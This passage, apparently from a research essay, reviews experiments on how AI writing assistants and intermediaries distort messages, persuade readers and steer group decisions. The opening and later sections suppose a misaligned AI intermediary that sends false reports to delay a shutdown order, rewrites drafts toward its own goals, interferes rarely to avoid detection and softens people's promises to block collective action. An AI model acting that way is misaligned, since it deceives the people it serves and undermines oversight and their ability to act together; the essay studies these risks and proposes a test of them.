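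An AI intermediary could also treat each message differently, which no broadcaster can do. It could delay one officer's orders and send another a false report that his colleagues had surrendered. But private messages don't create common knowledge, and a fake message carries none of the risk that makes a general's appearance on television convincing. So the AI would be better at keeping officers from acting together than at uniting them behind a new leader.

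The officers would also have to keep believing the AI's false reports despite what they heard elsewhere. The German conspirators' claim that the army had joined them held up for only an afternoon, but that might be long enough to delay a shutdown order.

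## Experiments on whether writers correct what AI changes

An AI that drafts or edits messages depends on the writer, who can change or discard the text before it goes out, much as the Moscow plotters depended on editors who could refuse to broadcast their announcements. In the experiments so far, writers mostly left the AI's text alone, even where it misrepresented them. Steering messages at this stage would mostly fail if writers usually corrected what the AI got wrong.

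### What writers changed when they could change anything

Röttger and colleagues ran the largest test. In their main study, 1,501 British adults each considered three political propositions, drawn at random from a pool of 100. For each proposition, they rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed at least two reasons as bullet points, and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. One of three AI models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o) then wrote another paragraph based on each participant's rating, bullet points or full paragraph. The researchers asked participants to edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion.

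Writers edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, and most of their edits were minor. On a similarity scale where 1 means two texts are identical, the median edited paragraph scored 0.96, which is roughly five words changed in a paragraph of 120. When the writers then chose which version they would use to explain their opinion to someone, they preferred the AI's paragraph in 63% of 4,503 cases and their own in 16%, and had no preference in the rest.

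Laziness probably doesn't explain why the writers left the AI's text alone, since they had already written their own paragraphs. In just over half of the cases where they preferred the AI's version, they said it reflected their opinion better than their own did. If they were right, leaving the text alone was sensible.

The readers' ratings suggest the writers were often wrong. The 10,017 blinded readers rated writers as 4.5 points out of 100 more extreme and 7.8 points more confident when they used AI. Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions with what the writers had said about themselves, and found that the AI paragraphs made those impressions less accurate. The distortions were much the same whether or not the researchers counted the writers' edits, so the edits can't have corrected much.

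Most writers had said they didn't want AI to make their political views seem more extreme, yet they approved texts that did. On a scale from 0 to 100, their average tolerance for this change was 35.0, compared with 80.8 for AI making their writing clearer.

AI changed how writers came across most when their own writing had made a weak impression. Writers whose own paragraphs put them at the 10th percentile for apparent confidence gained 18.3 points, while those at the 90th percentile gained 2.6. For a group planning to act together, this could matter more than the average shift. A worker who reads her colleagues' strike pledges can normally guess from a hesitant message that its sender might not join the strike. She loses that clue if an assistant makes hesitant and determined colleagues sound alike.

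Writing a full draft first reduced the distortion but did not eliminate it. Averaged over the 20 qualities that readers rated from 0 to 100, the distortion was 10.5 points when the AI received only a rating and 10.2 when it received bullet points. It fell to 6.0 when the AI was given a full paragraph to "improve" and 4.8 when it was given one to "rewrite". The three models differed little, with averages between 8.6 and 8.8.

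### Warnings, an instruction and a filter

People might leave these distortions in because they don't know about them. Röttger and colleagues tested this with 669 new writers. Most saw a pop-up notice before editing the AI paragraph and again before choosing between the versions. Some notices said that AI tends to make people's opinions seem more extreme and less open to change, some said that it makes writing clearer and more relevant, and some mentioned all four effects. None of the notices reliably changed how often people edited or which version they preferred. Without a notice, writers edited 23.1% of the paragraphs and preferred the AI's version 57.8% of the time.

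Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance probably isn't the reason. That conclusion is a little too strong, because the notices described what AI tends to do and didn't point to the sentence that overstated a writer's view. A tool that highlighted the sentence might work better, but they didn't test one. Each notice also went to only 154 to 185 writers, so the study could have missed a change of a few percentage points.

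Their third study, with 769 writers and 2,543 readers, tested whether the problem could be fixed in the AI itself. It focused on how AI exaggerates people's political views and gave the AI only bullet points, which had produced the most exaggeration in the main study. Without any intervention, AI made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme. A 113-word instruction to preserve the writer's position reduced this to 6.2 points, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

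A method called reranking did better:

1. The AI wrote ten candidate paragraphs instead of one.
2. A model trained on the readers' ratings from the main study predicted what position each candidate would seem to express.
3. Another model predicted, from the writer's bullet points, what position her own paragraph would seem to express.
4. The system showed her the candidate that came closest, with a somewhat heavier penalty for exaggerating her view than for toning it down.

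The intervention cut the exaggeration by more than half, to 3.4 points, but it also reduced how often writers preferred the AI's paragraph, from 58.9% of cases to 48.8%. Readers who find a writer extreme also tend to find her confident and clear, so a paragraph that made her seem less extreme also made her seem somewhat less confident and clear, and writers liked those two qualities.

A company that sold a less distorting assistant might therefore lose customers to a competitor whose assistant distorted more, even if all those customers disliked distortion in principle. Christiano's slow scenario describes this measurement problem.

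The same result is mildly reassuring about AI that weakens people's commitments, as the assistant in the warehouse example did when it turned "We are out on Monday" into a hope. People like to sound confident, so they would probably resist such an AI more than one that exaggerated their commitments. The resistance wouldn't be very strong, though, since writers still preferred almost half of the reranked paragraphs.

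### Essays that became neutral

Röttger and colleagues required everyone to look at an AI paragraph. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, let people decide how much to use AI. They asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write without AI and gave the other 55 a chat window with GPT-4o mini.

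Of these 55 people, 28 used AI for little or none of their text, and 12 of them refused to let it generate their essay at all. They avoided the problem by writing their essays themselves, mostly using AI for searching and advice, and their essays closely resembled those of people who had no AI. The instructions may have encouraged this approach by suggesting that people who didn't normally use AI treat it as a partner for ideas and feedback.

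The other 27 relied on the AI heavily. The share of their essays that took no side was 68.9% higher than in the control group, which wrote without AI. This is a relative increase, so if 30% of the control group's essays had been neutral, about 51% of the heavy users' essays would have been. Heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than the control group rated theirs, but they were about as satisfied with them. This suggests that people can notice a text doesn't sound like them and still not rewrite it.

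The researchers didn't assign anyone to heavy AI use. People with no strong opinion about money and happiness may have been the most willing to let AI answer, and they might have written neutral essays anyway. In this trial, heavy use was correlated with neutrality, but we can't tell how much of the neutrality came from the AI.

### What AI and people did with the same drafts

Abdulhai and colleagues also compared AI revision with human revision more directly. They used 86 student essays on whether self-driving cars are a good idea, written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised their essay in response to an expert's comments. The researchers gave the original drafts and the same comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku.

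To compare the results, the researchers converted each essay into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar essays end up close together. The students' revisions moved their essays short distances in various directions. The AI revisions moved them further and mostly in the same direction, into an area where no student's essay had been. AI also cut the number of pronouns by 40% to 60%, whereas the students' use of most kinds of words changed by less than 5%. Using fewer pronouns makes an essay sound academic, but it also makes promises harder to express, because they usually need an "I" or a "we".

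Sometimes the AI changed the argument as well. One student wrote that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars "since the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". When the researchers asked Claude Haiku to revise the grammar, it wrote "since the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the student's reason and no longer fits the conclusion. A careful writer would catch this on rereading, but the new sentence is grammatical and sounds like the original.

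The claim that AI changes the meaning of essays even when it is only supposed to fix grammar needs some qualification, because the models also had the expert's comments, many of which concerned claims, evidence and reasoning. Without the comments, the grammar revisions changed the essays much less. On one measure, the average shift was 0.013 without the comments and 0.042 with them for GPT-5 mini, and 0.012 without and 0.033 with them for Gemini. Much of the change probably came from the AI acting on comments that asked for more than grammar. The "minimal" edits are even weaker evidence, because the models were told to "rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count".

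### Shifts towards one side

Exaggeration and neutrality don't favour either side of a debate, but directional bias does. The audit by Tsirtsis and colleagues is the most useful evidence on it. The audit covered nine models from five families (Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen) and 13 contested topics, including gun control, nuclear energy and school uniforms. Besides improving existing posts, the models wrote new ones from single-sentence arguments, again with instructions to preserve the original meaning. For each text, the researchers worded the request in three ways and collected five responses to each wording.

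The other models' shifts were broadly similar to those of Gemma 3 12B, described earlier, although the shift wasn't statistically significant for a few combinations of model and topic. The main analysis kept only rewritten posts that stayed on the same side as the original, on the assumption that hardly anyone would publish a post that contradicted their own view. The bias therefore made supporters sound more supportive or opponents less opposed, which a writer could easily overlook.

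To check their scoring method, Tsirtsis and colleagues added political viewpoints to the models' instructions. As the added viewpoint became more conservative, the shift in favour of abortion weakened and then reversed. This makes it less likely that the measured bias was an artefact of the scoring. It also means that whoever writes an assistant's hidden instructions can choose the direction of its edits.

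No people took part in the audit, so it measures the text that a writer would see before making any corrections. Röttger and colleagues' editing rate gives a rough idea of how much bias would remain afterward. If writers edited 23% of the posts and every edit removed the bias completely, the other 77% would still carry it, before any amplification through a social network. The real share would probably be higher because most edits are small.

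### Why AI makes some texts more extreme and others more neutral

AI made British writers sound more extreme but made American essays more neutral. The studies differ in several ways that could explain this apparent contradiction.

| | Röttger and colleagues | Abdulhai and colleagues (trial) | Tsirtsis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI received | The writer's rating, reasons or paragraph | Whatever the person typed into the chat | A finished post or an argument |
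| Models | Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3, ChatGPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Nine, including Gemma 3 12B |
| Comparison | The same writer's own paragraph | Essays by other people without AI | The original text |
| Measure | Human readers' ratings from 0 to 100 | An AI judge's labels: for, against or neutral | Automatic scores from 0 to 1 |
| Result | More extreme | More often neutral | Shifted towards one side |

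The task is probably the most important difference. Every writer in the British study had to take a position before the AI wrote anything, so the AI had an opinion to argue for. Someone who asks a chatbot for an essay on whether money leads to happiness hasn't told it what to conclude, and it may well cover both sides. Self-selection could also have contributed, for the reason given above. The models may matter too, but neither study tested its models on the other's task, so we can't separate the effect of the models from that of the task.

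The measures also capture different things. Suppose two posts score 30 and 70 on a scale where 50 is neutral. If AI changes them to 25 and 75, both become more extreme, and if it changes both to 50, they become neutral, but the average stays at 50 in both cases. If it changes them to 35 and 75, the average rises to 55, although their average distance from neutral is still 20. Only this last change is a directional bias, and the British study's main result on extremity wouldn't show it.

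Each change would cause a different problem for collective action. If AI exaggerates people's views, opponents may look too far apart to negotiate. If it makes their views neutral, people who agree may not find out that they do. Of the three changes, only a shift towards one side would by itself make the group as a whole appear to hold a different opinion.

### Assistants with instructions to argue for one side

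The assistants in those studies had no instructions to change anyone's opinion, but *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) tested one that was built to promote a view. The researchers asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote without help, while others got suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. About a second and a half after a writer paused, a suggested continuation appeared, which the writer could accept word by word.

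At first, the biased writing assistant used by Jakesch and colleagues tended to go along with writers who argued strongly for the other side, so the researchers inserted a hidden reminder of its position just before the writer's latest sentence. Its suggestions then affected both what people wrote about social media, according to 500 independent judges, and the views they gave in a survey afterwards. Most participants didn't notice the bias, according to AIhub's *writing with ai help can shift your opinions* (2023), and a repeat on another topic also swayed people. The researchers had deliberately picked a topic on which few people have entrenched views, so the effect may have been larger than it would have been on abortion.

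*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, helps explain why people don't resist. The researchers had 19 people write with a similarly opinionated assistant, interviewed each of them while replaying the writing session, and analysed the records of 1,291 sessions. People often started reading suggestions before they had finished working out their own ideas, then built on whatever the assistant had proposed. Topics the assistant had suggested were much more likely to appear in the final text, even after the researchers accounted for text that people had accepted directly.

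These writers felt fully in control because they could always edit the text. But a writer can use editing to correct a text only if it differs from what she thinks. If the suggestions have already changed which arguments come to mind, the text will match her thoughts and she will find nothing to correct.

A larger experiment in 2026 tested this on more divisive issues, such as the death penalty and whether felons should vote. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, the information scientist Mor Naaman and his colleagues studied more than 2,500 people who wrote about such issues. Those who saw biased AI suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than those who didn't. The shift appeared even among people who accepted none of the suggestions. About three quarters of those who had AI support called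 its suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

Naaman's team told people before or after the task that the AI was biased, but these warnings failed too: "nothing helped", he said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. This is stronger evidence than the pop-up study because the outcome was what people believed, and people can't correct a changed opinion by editing a paragraph. It doesn't show how long the change lasted.

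Naaman now writes down his own thoughts before he asks AI for help. Röttger and colleagues found that a full draft roughly halved the distortion, which gives this habit some support.

### Whether people would be more careful when it matters

Participants in these studies wrote for strangers and had little to lose if a paragraph was badly worded. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that people might read AI text more carefully and edit it more when the stakes are higher.

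Incentives seem to make some difference. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), people with an incentive to be original tended to report using less of the AI's text, and described adding their own touches or rewriting it in their own voice. Participants were almost always dissatisfied with the AI's drafts, whereas the British writers usually preferred them. People's editing rate is therefore not fixed at 23%. But these findings are based on self-reports, and Bhat and colleagues' writers also believed they were in charge.

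Peer review offers some evidence from outside the laboratory. Detection software classified 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, as AI-generated, although the conference forbids such reviews and senior researchers in the field can see each reviewer's name. Abdulhai and colleagues compared reviews of about 9,000 papers that, according to the software, each had one review written entirely by a person and another entirely by AI. The AI reviews gave slightly higher scores (4.43 on average, compared with 4.13) and were more than twice as likely to mention reproducibility, while people commented more on clarity.

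So the risk to their reputations didn't stop many reviewers from submitting AI text with different priorities from their colleagues', but we don't know how carefully they read it first. The software also makes mistakes, and reviewers who delegate their reviews may be more lenient to begin with.

People also don't always have time to check a draft when the stakes are high. A union representative who could be fired has a good reason to read her message twice. An official with an hour to decide on a shutdown has a much better reason, but might approve the draft after a glance.

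AI's changes may be easier to catch when the writer and recipient know each other. A representative who has worked with the drivers for years can imagine how they will read "we hope to be able to take part", and the drivers may notice that it doesn't sound like her. The British participants had neither advantage, because they were explaining their views to an unspecified "someone" and their readers had never met them.

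The effect of repeated use is harder to predict. After a hundred messages, a writer might know her assistant's habits and correct them automatically, or she might have stopped reading its drafts. People in the studies by Röttger, Abdulhai and Bhat produced only one to three texts each, too few to show which happens.

The largest gap is that none of these experiments tested an AI that steers writers on purpose and chooses when to do it. The opinionated assistants pushed the same position in suggestion after suggestion, whether or not the writer was likely to accept it. A more capable system could use something like reranking, in which it writes ten drafts, predicts which ones the writer would approve, and shows her whichever of those best serves its own goal.

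An AI that rarely interfered would have a good chance of avoiding correction. If writers edit 23% of drafts regardless of content, a single altered message has a 77% chance of going out unedited, while the chance that ten altered messages all go out unedited is only 7%. Even a writer who corrects a change may not suspect interference. A representative who changes "we hope" back to "we will" has repaired her message, but she will most likely blame the AI's wording on a clumsy assistant.

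## Experiments on whether altered messages change readers and groups

Writers leave most of an AI's changes in place, so the effect of those changes depends on how readers respond. In experiments, AI-assisted text makes individual readers somewhat more trusting and easier to persuade. There is less evidence on groups, and it is less consistent. None of the experiments below secretly altered messages between people who had to act together.

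### Trust and persuasion among readers

Röttger and colleagues followed their work on writers with two experiments on 8,798 new readers. In the first, 802 people played a trust game using paragraphs from the main study. Each reader received 20p, read a paragraph and decided how much of the money to send to its author. The reader believed that the author would get three times that amount and could choose how much to return.

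Readers sent 1.56p more to writers who had used AI, about 8% of the 20p. The difference was 0.58p where the AI had changed other readers' impressions of the writer only a little in the main study, and 2.49p where it had changed them a lot.

In the second experiment, 7,996 people rated their agreement with political propositions from 0 to 100 before and after reading a paragraph about each. AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers 1.41 points further towards the writer's position than the writers' own paragraphs did. The advantage was 2.87 points where the AI had distorted a lot and was not significant where it had distorted little.

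The researchers couldn't assign distortion at random, so the result doesn't show that distortion itself persuades people. They chose the 200 pairs of paragraphs with the most distortion and the 200 with the least. Since AI distorts weak writing the most, the first set probably contains many weak human paragraphs, which a competent AI paragraph would easily beat.

The AI also helped each writer argue for their own position, so it would move a whole group in one direction only if it helped one side more than the other or was biased toward one side.

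### AI against debaters and canvassers

Effects are much larger when an AI argues with people directly. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. In the first three, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell people whether their partner was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

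| Human persuaders | Who they were | Points moved, compared with control | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 online survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 people with a median of about 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 top performers from a tournament of 1,154 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 semifinalists or better from major international competitions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
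| Coached debaters | 43 of the same debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had cash incentives, chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. Even so, none of the 275 persuaders in the first two studies had a larger estimated effect than the AI's average.

The AI's advantage came largely from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its fact-checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it only tied with the coached debaters. Accuracy seemed to matter little, since false claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones.

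In the fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, an AI increased the average donation by about 21p, and canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased it by about 7p.

These effects mostly faded. When the researchers contacted people again 5 to 10 months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

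These results are only indirect evidence about an AI that edits a friend's message. The edited message would have to be something the friend could plausibly have said. The AI would also lose most of the advantage it gets from writing more than a person would, because someone who asks a friend "are you in?" and gets 300 words of statistics will suspect something.

On the other hand, a hidden editor would benefit from the friend's credibility. All the persuaders in these experiments were strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that messages within existing relationships can be unusually effective. A person in an argument also knows that her partner wants to change her mind, while someone reading a friend's note may see no reason to resist. And an editor could be present every day, which might offset the fading. So we can't say whether a hidden editor's effect would be larger or smaller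 than those in the table.

### Trust between correspondents

Whether AI helps or harms a relationship seems to depend partly on whether people know it is being used. As mentioned earlier, suggested replies have increased trust between partners. But according to Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023), as summarised in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*, people may judge a message less favourably when they believe AI helped write it. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) reports that readers learn less about a sender's moral character from messages labelled as AI-assisted.

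*Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment on AI that speaks up for a dissenting junior colleague, using 24 Korean groups of three seniors and one junior. In some groups the AI relayed the junior's message, and in others it posted its own objections to the majority view. Decisions followed the seniors' preference in 80% of cases across all conditions, including groups without AI. The seniors discounted what they took to be a machine's opinion, and juniors whose views the AI had relayed felt ignored. An AI trying to steer a group would therefore have more influence if it left a person's name on the message.

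AI suggestions can also affect who keeps talking to whom, which bears more directly on alliances. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* reports an experiment in which 711 Americans discussed controversial topics in small chat rooms over four three-minute rounds and could move between rooms. Some received suggestions based on their own views, and others received suggestions that also took into account the views of others in the room.

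The first kind of suggestion left people about as sorted by opinion as before, while the second made the rooms significantly more mixed, even though many participants used few or none of the suggestions. In a separate, later experiment, the researchers simply told people to write in the more considerate way, which had no detectable effect.

This is good news about a well-meant design, but it also shows that a developer's choice of instructions can change whom people associate with. The experiment didn't test whether an AI instructed to drive people apart would succeed too. It might, or people might ignore suggestions that made them sound unpleasant.

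### What AI has changed about group decisions

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) used an AI mediator to combine the views of small groups into shared statements, which increased agreement and reduced division. Letting people see one another's opinions without the AI didn't have that effect. Whoever drafts a statement that everyone accepts has a lot of influence over what it leaves out, so a biased mediator could do harm because people find mediation useful.

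Mediators can also talk to each side separately. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) found that an AI prepared people for a negotiation roughly as well as professional mediators did. This finding is based on what people reported shortly afterwards, so it doesn't show whether the AI changed the deals.

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of steering in a group. In the larger of its two studies, 675 people in groups of three discussed how to divide real money among charities. Each group had one five-minute discussion without AI and two with AI facilitators that used different strategies. The facilitators didn't significantly improve agreement, but the average share for one charity, the Global Fund for Women, was 5.5 percentage points lower with one facilitator and 3.8 points lower with the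 other than without AI.

Nobody had told the facilitators to disfavour that charity. Judging from the transcripts, they seem to have repeated unusual proposals in their summaries and made those proposals look more official. Participants still preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive, although participation was no more equal than without one.

The analysis of steering was exploratory, meaning the researchers hadn't planned it as a main test. Nine charities and two facilitators made 18 comparisons, any of which could have shown an effect by chance. The usual correction for that many comparisons would require a p-value below about 0.003, and Parisi and colleagues report one below 0.001, so chance is an unlikely explanation. However, the direction of the steering varied by charity, and the facilitator was a visible participant that didn't alter people's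 own messages.

An AI facilitator can also change whether a group gets the right answer. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) gave 138 groups of three a hiring task in which each member held some private information, and the group could identify the best candidate only by pooling it. The AI, which did not know who the best candidate was, summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and challenged early agreement. All three members chose correctly in 15 of 46 groups without AI (33%) and in 26 of 46 groups with it (57%).

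The result was the same whether the AI addressed the whole group or messaged each member privately. Private messaging is more worrying for steering because no member could see what the AI told the other two.

*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025), an earlier and larger experiment, randomly assigned 281 groups to have no facilitator, a single message asking them to share information, a human facilitator, or an AI facilitator based on GPT-4o. Groups with the AI shared more information, but neither the AI nor the human facilitator had a significant effect on the final decision. The newer system used GPT-5 and chose more carefully when to intervene, which might explain the difference in results. But the newer experiment had only 46 groups per condition, so the true improvement could be much smaller than 24 points.

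AI facilitators that try to be neutral may not move opinions much. In *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026), 894 adults joined discussions with an AI facilitator instructed to stay neutral, and their support for contested motions rose by 0.15 points on a five-point scale. Discussion alone could cause a shift of that size.

### From a few points of opinion to a strike

We can't predict whether a group will act from a change in its average opinion alone. Suppose a strike needs 130 of 200 workers, and each walks out if her support is above 60 on a scale from 0 to 100. If support is spread evenly between 40 and 100, about 133 workers are willing. An AI that lowers everyone's support by 3 points, about as much as the most distorting paragraphs added to persuasion, leaves about 123, and the strike fails. If support is instead spread evenly between 50 and 100, 160 workers are willing at first and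 148 remain after the same drop, so the strike goes ahead.

Opinions may be the wrong thing to measure. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI systems ask 14,779 British adults to support real petitions. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other. But the versions of the AI that changed attitudes most did not get the most signatures, and the correlation between the two effects was close to zero (0.05 and 0.18).

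Attitudes changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. An AI trying to prevent a strike could similarly discourage workers who were ready to join without changing their opinions, and a survey of attitudes wouldn't detect this. But signing a petition takes very little effort, and the experiments only tried to get people to act, so they don't show how easily an AI could stop people from acting.

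Promises seem to matter a great deal when people have to rely on each other. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), people repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with an AI partner, and a single exchange of messages beforehand raised cooperation from 49% to 84%. Chatting before every round added less than one percentage point. Losing or weakening that first exchange could therefore greatly reduce cooperation. But the AI in this experiment was the partner, so the result doesn't show what happens when an AI relays messages between two people and changes what they promise.

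### An experiment that would test the missing step

Researchers could test this with groups of six. Everyone receives £5 and decides privately whether to stake it. If at least four people stake their money, each of them gets £12, but if fewer do, those who staked lose their £5. A person who cares only about the money should take part if she thinks the chance of success is above 5/12, or about 42%, so what she expects of the others matters more than her opinion of the plan.

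Before deciding, the six exchange messages for ten minutes through a chat system. *Intersubjective Model of AI-mediated Communication* describes a prototype that could be adapted for this, because it already shows different participants different versions of a message. The researchers assign each group at random to one of three conditions:

- No intermediary. Every message arrives as its sender wrote it.
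- A neutral intermediary. An AI rewords messages for clarity and tries to preserve every commitment.
- A biased intermediary. The same AI rewords messages about as much but softens promises, so that "I'm in" arrives as "I'd like to be in".

The main comparison is between the two AI conditions, because it separates the effect of the bias from the effect of AI rewording itself. The main outcome is whether at least four people stake their money. Participants would also rate how much they like the plan and guess how many others will join. If the bias lowered the success rate and these guesses but not the ratings, it would have stopped willing people from acting together without changing their opinion of the plan.

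The number of groups matters more than the number of people, since each group produces one decision. If 60% of groups succeeded with the neutral AI, the researchers would need about 170 groups per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 45%. With three conditions and six people per group, that makes 510 groups and 3,060 people, less than half the number who took part in the persuasion experiment by Röttger and colleagues.

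A fourth condition could better resemble a misaligned AI that interferes rarely. It would deliver every message unchanged except for one promise, which only the sender would see. People might recover the missing promise by asking "did you say yes or no?", and researchers could use the chat records to count how often they did.

Losing £5 is much less serious than losing a job, and strangers can't tell when a message sounds unlike its sender. Recruiting existing groups, such as sports teams or tenants' associations, would help with the second problem. After the experiment, the researchers would have to explain carefully who had really promised what, because the members would have to go on trusting one another.

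## How much correspondence passes through deployed AI systems, and what they do to it

Researchers can put an AI between any two participants in an experiment, but a deployed AI affects only the messages it handles. The case for worrying about AI intermediaries would be much stronger if they already handled most human correspondence, and whether they do depends on the task. Drafting leaves text that outsiders can examine, while summarising and sorting mostly don't.

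### How many people write with AI

AI almost certainly does not draft most of the world's correspondence. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) cites an estimate that 17.8% of the world's working-age population used generative AI by early 2026. Even if AI drafted every message these people sent, they would have to send about 4.6 times as many messages per person as non-users for AI to draft half of the total. Some people may use AI without realising it, for instance by tapping a suggested reply, but this is unlikely to make up the difference.

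Enock and Margetts surveyed 2,002 British adults in December 2025 and found that about 68% used a chatbot at least once a week. Of these regular users, 64% said they used it "very often" for practical tasks. Those tasks included coding and looking up facts as well as generating text, so the figure doesn't measure how many people had AI write to their colleagues or friends.

The 68% is probably too high as well. The respondents came from an online panel, and 59% of them had a degree. A 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC, which Enock and Margetts cite, found that only 35% of people in the UK used such tools weekly.

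*Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) describes a collection of almost one million ChatGPT conversations from 2024 in which requests for help with text were the most common kind. Abdulhai and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chatterji and colleagues for the similar conclusion that people use language models most often for writing, editing and generating ideas. But the text people want help with may be a school essay or a product description rather than a message to someone.

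### AI-written text in public

Biomedical research is the clearest case of a field in which most papers appear to be written with AI help. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) examined about 1.2 million open-access papers from 2017 to 2025 for 379 words, such as "delves" and "potential", that became much more common once researchers had chatbots.

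They projected each word's trend from 2018 to 2022 forward and compared the projection with the word's actual use. By December 2025, for example, they expected 33% of abstracts to contain the word "these", but 50% did. AI must therefore have added the word to at least 17 of every 67 abstracts that would otherwise have lacked it, so it was involved in at least 25% of abstracts. Counting a single word misses many papers that AI was involved in, so they repeated the calculation with larger sets of words and got an estimate of 89% for full papers.

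A paper counts towards the 89% if AI left traces anywhere in it. In random 255-word passages, the share was 68% for discussion sections and 32% for methods sections. The estimate for all of 2025 was 85% for papers from South Korea and 28% for papers from the UK, so much of this use is probably help with English rather than with the argument. The method assumes that researchers' own vocabulary has kept to its earlier trend. If they have picked up words like "delves" from reading AI text, the estimate is too high. However, a publisher's survey in mid-2025 also found that over 70% of researchers used AI for writing assistance.

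Peer reviews are closer to correspondence, because each one goes to a few people who have to make a decision. Detection software classified 21% of the reviews for the ICLR 2026 conference as AI-generated. If each paper gets four reviews, and each review independently has a 21% chance of being AI-generated, 61% of papers would get at least one AI-generated review.

On social media, AI writes a larger share of long posts than of short ones. The detection company Pangram analysed 1,002,627 posts in spring 2026 from people who had installed its browser extension and agreed to share their data, according to PPC Land. Its software classified 41% of LinkedIn posts longer than 250 words as fully AI-generated, and 30% of those between 50 and 250 words, according to The Decoder. On X the shares were 29% and 9%, and on Reddit 13% and 3%. Replies on Reddit, the closest thing to correspondence in the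 data, were 98% human-written.

Pangram counted posts that its users saw during what 404 Media describes as ordinary scrolling, so widely seen posts were more likely to enter the sample. People who install an AI detector may also read different things from other people.

The rest of the web has less AI text, mainly because much of it is old. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of 10,000 English-language pages collected in July 2026. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, the share was 35%, according to the Pew Research Center. The detector also flagged about 1% of .com pages from January 2021, nearly two years before ChatGPT. Those were presumably mistakes, and their low rate suggests that mistakes explain only a small part of the 10%.

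### What detectors miss

Pangram excluded texts under 50 words. The warehouse representative's "We are out on Monday" has five words and her assistant's softened version has eight, so this kind of count would have excluded both. Much private correspondence is similarly short, and outsiders can't normally read it.

Detection is also based on AI's style, which is a poor guide to how much an AI has changed a message. A detector might flag a message that an assistant translated faithfully and miss one in which it altered a single word. It can't detect an idea that a writer takes from a suggestion and puts in her own words, which is how opinionated assistants seem to have influenced people in experiments.

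Counting the users of a built-in writing tool, by contrast, can underestimate how much AI text a platform carries. LinkedIn's chief executive said in 2025 that fewer people than expected used its AI to polish their posts, according to Dataconomy. He pointed out that people who are called out on LinkedIn can lose economic opportunities. A year later, Pangram found that AI had written two fifths of the long posts Pangram's users saw there, so many people had presumably pasted in text from a chatbot.

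### Summaries, sorting and a change at LinkedIn

Email services and messaging apps such as Gmail, Outlook and WhatsApp also offer AI summaries. A summary leaves the original message intact, so no detector could find it by examining sent messages. The number of people who have such an app overstates how many rely on summaries, because it includes people who have never opened one and people who always read the original. A more useful measure would be the share of messages for which the recipient read only the summary, which a provider could estimate from its own records. AI agents that answer mail by themselves would be even harder for outsiders to count, because their replies go out under the user's name.

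The claim that AI handles most correspondence is easiest to defend for sorting. Spam filters have used machine learning for years, and large email services run practically all incoming mail through them. If such filters count as AI intermediaries, AI probably already handles most email. Hancock and colleagues left email filters out of their definition, and a spam filter does seem very different from an AI that rewrites people's promises. But a filter can withhold a message, and withholding a message was enough to stop Granovetter's crowd.

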